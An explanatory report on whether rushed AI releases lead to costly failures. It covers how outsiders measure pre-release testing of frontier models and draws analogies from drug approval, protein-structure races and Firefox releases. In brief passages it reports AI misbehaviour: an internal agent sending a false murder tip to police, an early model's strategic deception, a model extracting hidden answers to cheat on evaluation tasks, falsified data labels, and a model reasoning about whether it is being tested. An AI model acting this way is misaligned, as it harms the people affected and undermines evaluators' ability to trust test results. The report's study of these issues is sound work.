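# Whether rushed AI deployment leads to costly failures

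## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Companies that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems must decide how long to test each one before deployment, when customers, staff or the public start using it. Testing costs money, and each week of it gives rivals more time to get ahead. Many people nevertheless believe that a developer that cuts testing short will later lose more through repairs, regulatory action and a damaged reputation than it gained by releasing early.

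The claim has weaker and stronger versions. In an April article on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), Fortune (2025) wrote that "rushing blindly ahead leads to failure". The business magazine Raconteur cited botched orders at McDonald's drive-throughs and a chatbot's bad advice that cost Air Canada a refund, and said such mistakes are costly and damage a company's reputation. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge went further in February 2026. The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026) quotes him on a promising technology that is "not as rigorously tested as you would like it to be", with "unbearable" commercial pressure behind it.

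Fortune's claim was about a company that wastes its own money, while Wooldridge's was about a disaster that would hit a whole field, as the Hindenburg fire of 1937 ended passenger travel by airship, even on airships with a clean safety record.

Every version of the claim assumes four steps, each leading to the next. The developer spends less time checking the product before release. The product goes out with more faults. The faults cause harm that somebody records in an incident database, a complaint or a court file. Finally, the developer bears a cost for that harm. Any of these steps can fail to happen. A team may halve its testing time by automating the tests, without letting more faults through. A fault may be trivial, or it may hurt people who never find out what caused the harm or who have nobody to sue.

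Because the probabilities of the links multiply, a story that sounds likely at every step can be unlikely as a whole. Suppose, using invented numbers, that cutting tests short leaves an extra serious fault in half of all launches, that one such fault in five does recorded harm, and that one recorded harm in three costs the developer a noticeable sum. Then 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/30, so only one rushed launch in thirty leads to a noticeable cost in this way. If that launch costs the developer $300 million, the average is still $10 million per rushed launch, and rushing pays only where the developer would lose more than that by releasing later. A rushed launch can also cost money without any recorded harm, since a developer that finds the fault before anyone is hurt still has to pay for the repair.

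Much of the writing on AI competition concerns the early part of the chain. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), developers respond to a rival's breakthrough with releases of their own, often cutting short planned safety evaluations. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants score a question, read one another's comments and score again. It lists racing as a risk because it makes unsafe and error-prone releases more likely. This is useful, informed opinion, but the study did not count releases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the rewards of reliability can change the outcome. This applies to every link in the chain, so an analyst has to establish the effect in each setting.

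### Haste and its look-alikes

A deployment is rushed if the developer checks the system less before release than its own earlier practice, or a stated standard, would require. That practice or standard has to exist before the launch. Otherwise observers will call a launch rushed because it failed, an error known as outcome bias, and the claim becomes true by definition.

Frequent releases are the practice most often mistaken for rushed deployment. A company that releases every two weeks is not rushing if it runs the same tests each time. In Briefly's *The AI balancing act your company can't afford to fumble in 2026*, a digest of a ZDNET article, one speaker says that "a lot of the most responsible teams actually move really fast". *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025) describes a case that fits this remark. A large company put a dozen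 data scientists in an innovation group, but few people adopted their inventions because they solved no core business problem. The company then started again with small teams that included people from the business units. These teams had a working prototype within a month and a first release six weeks later.

Thin validation, meaning little or no evidence before release that a product works in real use, is harder to distinguish from haste because haste can cause it. But a team can also spend two years running the wrong tests. For example, engineers might test a speech system only on clean studio recordings when its customers will be talking over a diesel engine. More time on the same tests would not show whether the system works for those customers.

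A carefully run AI project can also fail because the idea behind it was bad. TechTarget's *AI deployments gone wrong* includes Amazon's tool for screening job applicants, which learned from ten years of mostly male applications and marked down résumés that mentioned "women's". Amazon did not rush the tool. It worked on it for years, tried to remove the bias, and gave up in 2018 before full deployment. It is also doubtful that McDonald's rushed its drive-through system, a common example of hasty deployment. According to TechTarget, the company began that project with IBM in October 2021, tried the system at roughly a hundred locations, and stopped in July 2024. Nearly three years of limited trials does not suggest a rush, though McDonald's may well have needed better evidence before the system took real orders. TechTarget itself mostly blames unclear business goals, weak management of change,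 and staff who do not trust the output.

### The costs, and who bears them

Remediation is the work a developer does after release to fix, restrict or withdraw a faulty product. It ranges from an overnight patch to a recall, which is the formal correction or removal of a product already on the market and can take the form of a software update. Regulatory action covers investigations, fines, and orders to change or stop selling a product, along with the expense of responding to them. The two can occur together. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had sent a false murder tip to the police and tried to fill in visa applications (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*). The White House ordered Anthropic and the other leading developers to disclose any such incidents at once and to help the affected organisations repair the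 damage. The order applied to all of these companies, regardless of how carefully each had tested.

Lost reputation is vaguer, and becomes a cost only when customers, investors or staff act on it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives an example from the prospectus that Anthropic published before its stock-market listing, in which the company said customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protection. But Anthropic attributed this risk to its dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose. A developer can therefore lose reputation and sales without rushing a deployment.

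All of these are private costs, which fall on the developer or the company that deploys the system. A failure can also have external costs, which fall on users, bystanders or society. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, uses the same prospectus to show the difference. About 30% of the filing deals with risk, but Chakravorti objects that it covers harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. His own register of 103 AI risks starts with the people harmed, such as a Dutch resident whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged.

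Law can change which costs are private and which are external. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm is responsible for it regardless of negligence or intent. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who is responsible if the animal mauls someone, no matter how good the fence was. Applied to AI, the rule would turn some external costs into private ones, and rushed deployments that are profitable today might no longer be.

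### Three positions

The best-known defenders of the usual claim, that haste costs the developer more than it gains, are at Anthropic. "No one says 'we want a less safe product'", its president Daniela Amodei told WIRED, in an interview that Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* summarises. According to Fortune (2026), her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, credits the company's safety-first positioning with persuading corporate buyers that its models carry less risk than competitors'. The headline of Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* also links safety to sales. One expert in the Delphi study expected developers to want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident, because of the backlash that would follow.

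This is evidence that safety attracts customers, or at least that a company whose brand is safety believes it does. It is weaker evidence that customers reward longer testing, because they may reward a reputation for care without being able to see whether the latest model was tested for four weeks or eight. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's admission that the company struggles to balance safety with profits, which suggests that the two sometimes conflict.

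OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argues for releasing AI systems early and correcting them quickly, a policy it calls iterative deployment. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's reasoning that AI improves in a series of steps, so the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system" while people are using it. OpenAI contrasts this policy with its earlier decision to withhold GPT-2, a 2019 language model, for fear of misuse, and now considers that kind of caution disproportionate. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputes this history. In Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company*, he replies that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, so the cautious launch was itself iterative. If Brundage is right, staged release is one form of checking, and an argument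 for it does not justify skipping the others. The case for early release is strongest where faults are small, quickly noticed and easy to reverse, as with a wrong burger order but not a leak of medical records, which meets none of these conditions.

A more cynical view is that haste does damage but shipping first is still profitable, because other people bear most of the cost of pulling back. After trouble with Anthropic's model Fable 5, Information Matters (2026) predicted that the company would recover and that the costs would fall on businesses that had just built products around the model and on subscribers who could not get a clean refund. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the more general point that companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

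Part of the disagreement arises because people don't say what they are comparing haste with. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race in which each company trims its safety work to keep up with the others, until winning is barely worth it, even counting the advantages of being first, such as data, talent and customers who would find it expensive to switch. In such a race, each company is much worse off than if they all waited, but still better off rushing than waiting alone. The claim that "haste costs the developer more than it gains" is therefore true only on the first comparison.

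If the usual claim is right, hasty launches should earn their developers less than comparable careful ones. The other two views predict that hasty launches earn as much or more, but they differ on harm to other people, which should be low if quick correction works and high if others bear the losses. Telling the three views apart therefore requires evidence on both developers' earnings and harm to others.

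### Why a list of failures is not enough

People usually support the claim with a list of products that were rushed and then failed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a list accurately names twenty failures from 200 rushed launches, and that there were also 200 careful launches.

| | Failed | Did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 20 (the list) | 180 |
| Careful | 5, or perhaps 40 | 195, or perhaps 160 |

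With the first pair of numbers in the bottom row, rushed launches fail 10% of the time and careful ones 2.5%, so rushed launches fail four times as often. With the second pair, careful launches fail 20% of the time, so rushing looks safer. The list is the same in both cases. The other three cells are hard to fill, because rushed products that work don't make the news and some careful firms may have gone under before anyone could count them (survivorship bias).

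The 200 in each row is the denominator, the number of products, users or miles by which an analyst divides failures to get a rate. Some AI statistics have a denominator but still don't show whether rushed projects fail more often. Lazzaro cites an S&P Global survey of over 1,000 respondents in which the share of companies that had scrapped most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% in 2024 to 42% in 2025. The survey figures don't separate rushed projects from careful ones, so they give the table's column totals but leave its rows blank. The average company in the survey also dropped 46% of its proofs of concept (small trial versions) before deploying them, and cancelling a weak project before release is arguably a sign of care.

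Even a full table can mislead because of confounders, which are third factors that affect both haste and failure and so create a false link between them. Company size is an obvious candidate. Imagine that large companies make 80 hasty launches and 20 careful ones, and that 30% of each kind end in a recorded failure because journalists watch large companies closely. Small companies make 20 hasty launches and 80 careful ones, and 5% of each kind end in a recorded failure. In total, 25 of the 100 hasty launches fail, compared with 10 of the 100 careful ones, so haste seems to multiply the failure rate by two and a half even though it makes no difference among companies of the same size. Comparing large companies only with other large ones removes this false link, but an analyst can do that only for confounders somebody has thought of and measured.

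The cleanest way to isolate a cause is an experiment that changes one factor and holds the others constant. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses this design. Two participants compete in each of three versions of a game, which differ only in how much private risk a player can run. A difference in behaviour between the versions then points to the private risk. But participants in a game are not product teams, and no company will let a researcher choose at random which of its products skip testing.

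That leaves natural experiments, in which something unrelated to product quality makes some releases faster than others. For example, the organisers of a trade fair might hold it a month earlier than planned when that year's products are already half built. Every exhibitor would lose a month of testing, however good its product. If those products then failed more often than the previous year's, and little else had changed between the two years, the lost month would be the most likely reason. A deadline that a company sets for itself is much less useful as evidence, because a manager who is sure of a product may pick an early date and one with doubts a late date, which would make rushing look safer than it is.

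## How haste in AI releases is measured

Hasty AI launches are hard to tell from careful ones because nobody outside an AI company sees all its testing. In some fields, researchers use a stand-in for haste, such as the absence of clinical studies for a medical device, and plaintiffs sometimes allege haste in lawsuits. The record is a little better for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, because developers and outside testers often publish dates.

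### What outsiders can count

The obvious measure of haste, the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, is hard to determine because developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch and seldom announce when they stopped. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released in November 2025, is an exception because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a day-by-day account of testing it. METR received what turned out to be the final version on 7 November, about twelve days before the release.

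Developers sometimes use a model's system card, a document that describes its tests and known risks, to report how much time outside testers had. They seldom give the same figure for their own staff, who may well do most of the testing, so the outside testers' time is only part of the total.

The version that testers receive also matters. Many test a checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Early access gives the developer time to fix what testers find, but the findings may then not apply to the released model. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* includes a dated list of the models Apollo has tested for deception and sabotage. For example, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in more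 strategic deception than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied, but that result doesn't establish how the released version behaved. Safeguards can also change late. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of the model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

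The time between releases is the easiest measure to calculate. An OpenAI model appears on Apollo's list every 86 days on average from September 2024 to November 2025, and every 48 days from then until September 2026. Apollo did not test every OpenAI model, so the real gaps between releases are shorter. Several later entries also seem, from their version numbers, to be updates of models testers already knew, so the shorter gaps after November 2025 are not in themselves a sign of haste.

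Finally, an analyst can check whether a safety report came out at launch, though this measure can rank two launches in the opposite order from testing time. Outside experts spent about two and a half months trying to make GPT-4o misbehave before OpenAI launched it in May 2024, but the system card came out only on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on launch day, 3 September, but Apollo had only three days to test the model. A prompt report can also contain errors. Nearly three weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly.

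### The Financial Times report

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and that the sources thought OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, and quotes one who called the change "reckless".

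Part of the complaint was about the choice of tests. Testers can fine-tune a model (train it further on specialised data) to find out how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints its testers used were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that there is no agreed requirement to fine-tune models for testing.

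The newspaper compares the whole six-month testing period for GPT-4 with the "days" that individual testers got for later models, so the two figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but did not state how long each had the model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini system card gives 15 days as the length of METR's work on o3, which came out a few days after the newspaper's report, while METR reported three weeks. Other testers may have had less than a week, as the newspaper's sources said, but at least one had about two or three weeks.

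### Stated testing times, 2025 and 2026

Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by the blogger miclchen. An AI model gathered them from public documents, and miclchen spot-checked the results. The entries for o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max match the original documents, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes directly from Apollo.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Stated time |
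|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks, on earlier versions |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks, on early and final versions |
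| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two pre-release versions |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days, on a near-final version |

The testing windows in the table don't shrink steadily. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, so very short windows existed well before the Financial Times wrote about them, and METR's windows then grew longer during 2025. Whether o3 was rushed by OpenAI's own standards therefore depends on which earlier model it is compared with. It probably was rushed compared with GPT-4, but METR had more time with o3 than with o1-preview or GPT-4.5. The two shortest windows are from 2026, but they belong to other testers, who were testing for other things. METR's own series stops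 there because its report on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) gives no duration.

A standard set by someone other than the developer avoids the problem of picking a baseline. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has provided one since July 2025. It considers at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of the stated times in the table reaches that length. GPT-5 comes closest, since METR received a first version 20 business days before launch, though it did its evaluation in three weeks. The launches after July 2025 were not necessarily hasty, because a developer may have tested for much longer than any one outsider did. Models released before then had no such standard to meet.

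A stated evaluation period can also exaggerate how much testing took place. METR got an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and the final version on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. Most of the published results therefore come from the second half of what METR describes as a two-week evaluation.

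### Why days are a poor measure of care

Computers can test faster than people. For the Astra launch, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff's use and counted how often the model misbehaved. If a fault shows up at random in one task out of every 10,000, the chance of missing it in 54,000 tasks is (1 − 1/10,000)^54,000, or about 0.45%. A team that checked 50 tasks a day by hand would need almost three years to check 54,000.

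The number of testers also matters. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, assigned more than 70 experts to GPT-5 for several weeks. If each spent ten days on it, that would be 700 days of work, while a team of six with three days has 18. How much access testers have matters too. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said greater access than usual and better methods had made METR's evaluation of GPT-5 more meaningful than its earlier ones.

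A small update needs less testing than a new kind of model. METR had already examined GPT-5, so it mainly checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fitted the existing trend. It estimated the model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. This was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and METR concluded that the new model was a low-risk incremental improvement.

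METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but more time with the existing tasks would probably not have made the same measurement reliable, because the model cheated on many of them. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. It needed tasks that were harder to cheat on.

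Developers also point to monitoring after release. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers have it use tools. Monitoring can stop a missed fault from doing much damage, so a developer might reasonably accept a shorter test. But it starts when customers are already exposed, so a launch with less testing and more monitoring is still hasty, even if it turns out to be safe.

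### Why a short window can still matter

Running many copies of a model at once helps testers find rare faults that appear quickly, but not faults that develop slowly. If a model goes wrong only after a week on the same job, a three-day test cannot reveal the fault, however many copies run.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model meant for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. This is probably the best evidence that a period of use reveals problems that tests miss, though it comes from one company's account of one model.

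Testers also need time to design experiments, which is hard to automate when nobody yet knows what to look for. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and had less time than that for testing. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Apollo did report results for GPT-6 Astra, which falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also reasoned openly about whether it was in a test in 41–51% of samples. Given this awareness and the three-day window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

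A very short window before release rules out some kinds of checking, but a long one doesn't prove that the developer was careful. An analyst could reasonably treat three days as a warning sign but read very little into the difference between two weeks and three.

Some faults arise too early for any test of the finished model to catch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have prevented the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. For faults like this, the number of days before release is the wrong measure of haste.

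### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors.

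People in this position could fill many of the blanks in the table by finding out when the developer settled on a final version, how long its staff tested it, which tests they dropped, and whether a bad result ever changed a launch date. Transluce's project comes closest. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people for four months, covering training and internal use as well as evaluations. But Apollo wants to know whether models try to subvert human control, and none of the four areas it lists is about how much time the company spends on testing.

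The companies also keep some control over what is published. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions. A company might also want to keep its testing schedule confidential, because it reveals a good deal about the release schedule. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access in OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI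 to do any of this.

The new arrangements may even make data on testing times for individual models scarcer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month, whether or not a launch was near. That is a sensible way to study risks inside a company, but it doesn't show how many days of testing each model had before release.

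No public dataset appears to link testing times to later failures. The list by miclchen records nothing after launch day, and its 13 entries, from three companies, cover only cases where somebody chose to disclose a testing time. Adding failures to the list would help, but the number of users is a likely confounder, because a company's most important models probably get both the most testing and the most users to report failures. Until a dataset includes testing times, failures and user numbers, nobody can say how many extra faults get through when a developer cuts a week of testing. This is the central gap in the evidence that haste leads to costly failures.

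## What rushing did in drug approval, science and software

Researchers in some other fields have come closer to measuring what happens when people cut checking short. Drug regulators hurry before holidays and legal deadlines, and structural biologists hurry to publish before their rivals. In both fields the time pressure comes at least partly from outside the product, and someone records what later goes wrong. In software, by contrast, many engineers believe that frequent releases improve the product. Researchers were able to test this belief using the web browser Firefox.

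### Drug approvals before holidays

Before a company can sell a new drug, it must convince a regulator that the drug is safe and that it works. The application can run to 100,000 pages. Besides deciding whether to approve the drug, reviewers settle the dose, the conditions it may treat and the warnings on its label. A reviewer in a hurry could therefore approve a dangerous drug, approve a good drug at an unsafe dose, or overlook a harmful interaction with another medicine.

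*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators approve more drugs in December, in the last ten days of each month and before national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in the three Asian countries.

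Cohen and colleagues know of no regulator with a year-end target for approvals, and the reporting year of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ends in September. They conclude that reviewers like to finish pending work before a break. This makes the holidays close to a natural experiment, because the date of Thanksgiving is unrelated to a drug's chemistry.

The study then counted reports of adverse effects, which are harms that doctors, patients or manufacturers suspect a drug of causing. It compared drugs for the same disease that regulators had approved in the same year. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than the others, in both the US and the EU. The European estimate is statistically significant, while the American one narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. Drugs approved in the last ten days of a month had about 24% more reports in the US but only about 8% more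 in the EU.

Two further results fit the idea that haste was the cause. Drugs the FDA approved in the week before Thanksgiving had more adverse effects, but drugs European regulators approved that week did not. December drugs also did worse in years when reviewers had left more of their work until then. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, the average December drug had about 10% more reports of adverse effects.

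Popular drugs collect more reports because more people take them, so the study adjusted for the size of each drug's US market. Drugs approved in December still had more reports than others. They were also no more novel, which makes it less likely that reviewers had been saving their hardest cases for the end of the year.

Companies timing their riskiest applications for a busy December cannot explain the pattern. To get a decision in December, a company would have to apply in February for a standard ten-month review, or in June for a six-month priority review. Drugs due in December on this basis had no more adverse effects than others. But this result also weakens the paper's explanation slightly. If December reviews are lax, and many of the drugs due in December are approved then, those drugs should show some of the extra harm. The estimate is imprecise and reviews don't always finish on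 schedule, so this is far from a refutation. Still, reviewers choose which pending drugs to finish before a holiday, and they may choose differently in December in some way that the data don't capture.

Cohen and colleagues also roughly estimated the harm. The US and the EU together approve about 77 drugs each December, and the average drug approved in other months has about 1,200 reported adverse effects. A 20% excess is 77 × 1,200 × 0.2, or about 18,500 extra reports a year. In the American data, 7.6% of reports concern deaths, which gives about 1,400 extra deaths. Less conservative assumptions give up to 9,000. These estimates count every death that a drug was suspected of causing, whether or not it did, and leave out the patients who benefited from a hasty approval. If regulators are normally too cautious, the haste could do more good than harm, though it would be odd to relax the standard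 only in December.

Reviewers bear almost none of this harm. Everyone can see how many drugs an agency has approved, but the harm may take years to emerge, and nobody gets credit for preventing harm by rejecting a drug. Cohen and colleagues think this is why reviewers in a hurry tend to approve drugs rather than reject them.

### Drug approvals before legal deadlines

The evidence on formal deadlines is older and more disputed. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency had to review priority drugs within six months and most others within twelve. Congress cut the twelve-month deadline to ten months in 1997. If the FDA missed its deadlines, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in staff funding. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved just before these deadlines were more likely to have safety problems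 later, but FDA officials challenged the finding.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with data from a longer period. They calculated the chance that the FDA would approve a pending drug in each month of its review. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before 1992 there was no such peak. For standard drugs, a peak appeared in the twelfth month, and when the deadline moved to ten months, the peak moved too. This pattern is hard to explain unless the deadlines affected when reviewers made their decisions.

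The deadlines may also have made the decisions worse, but this is less certain. The study followed 337 drugs and compared those that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. The deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning (the most serious kind of label warning) and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Few drugs ever leave the market for safety reasons, so the withdrawal estimate is especially imprecise. The study's standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the true effects could be modest or very large.

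FDA staff had complained of being rushed. In a 2003 survey by the government's inspector general, they were worried about the end of the review, when they consult outside advisers and finish writing the label. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the harm arises at this stage. They found that drugs under the deadline system were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs had been. Their evidence that drugs approved right at the deadline were less likely than others to go before a committee is weaker, because the difference was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

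In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the main finding. They argued that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounders. After correcting the data and including more of these confounders, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also challenged the 2008 paper. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported on a later study in which FDA officials examined more than 200 drugs. The officials found that how close a drug came to its deadline did not help predict whether it would get a boxed warning or leave the market.

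FDA officials have an obvious interest in defending FDA reviews, but they also know the drugs' files better than outsiders do. The larger problem is that so few drugs were withdrawn. The later study had only 11 withdrawals, so it could easily have missed a real effect, and the figure of 6.92 is uncertain for the same reason.

Drugs approved near the deadline might also have more problems even if the last-minute rush did no damage. Reviewers can approve easy drugs early, so the drugs left near the deadline probably include more of those they had doubts about. Carpenter and colleagues matched drugs on features such as novelty, but datasets don't record reviewers' private doubts. The holiday study is less exposed to this objection because a holiday can fall at any point in a drug's review, so it is better evidence that hurried checking lets more faults through, even though its effect is much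 smaller.

### Races to publish protein structures

Neither drug study measured how many hours of checking the reviewers skipped. A study of structural biology comes closer to measuring this, since it has figures for both speed and quality.

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Several teams may be working on the same protein without knowing how far along the others are, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost such a race received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal.

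In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the same two economists modeled how this pressure affects the work. In their model, each extra week a team spends on a protein's structure improves it but also gives rivals another week to publish first. Important proteins attract more rivals, so teams working on them have more reason to stop early. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their worst work on the most important proteins.

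To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They predicted its future citations from facts available at the time, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The important ones were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, and the quality of the results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a typical important structure is worse than about three quarters of the unimportant ones.

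The measures of quality here are objective. One is resolution, the finest detail that the experimental data can show, which a scientist cannot improve by writing a better paper.

The main objection is that important proteins may be harder to solve. Adjusting for complexity made little difference to the results, but nobody can measure every kind of difficulty. A comparison with scientists who had less reason to race is more convincing. Structural genomics groups received government money to solve a wide variety of proteins, and only about 20% of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty explained the low quality of important structures, the link between importance and low quality should have been just as strong in these groups' work. It was weaker, as we would expect if racing was to blame.

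Hill and Stein also surveyed scientists from several fields, randomly varying how much competition a project seemed to face. With more competition, scientists expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. They may act differently in a laboratory than they predicted in the survey, but random assignment rules out the explanation that the more competitive projects were harder.

Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Improving a structure nearly always requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on redoing hasty work, and a wider range of cost assumptions gives $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. They conclude that it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down.

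This directly supports part of the usual claim about haste, that repairing rushed work costs more than doing it carefully would have. But the team that rushed keeps the credit for being first and doesn't have to pay for the repair, since another laboratory can spend the $120,000.

### Firefox and the case for frequent releases

Firefox offers a test of whether less time between software releases always means more faults. In 2011 its developer, Mozilla, switched from a longer, traditional release cycle to publishing a major new version every six weeks. *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes the worry that shorter cycles put developers and testers under more pressure.

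In an earlier paper, *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared versions from before and after the change. They measured how often the browser crashed, how long it typically ran before crashing, and what proportion of its bugs were found after release. Under the six-week cycle, users did not meet significantly more of these post-release bugs and developers fixed bugs faster, but the browser tended to crash sooner after it was started.

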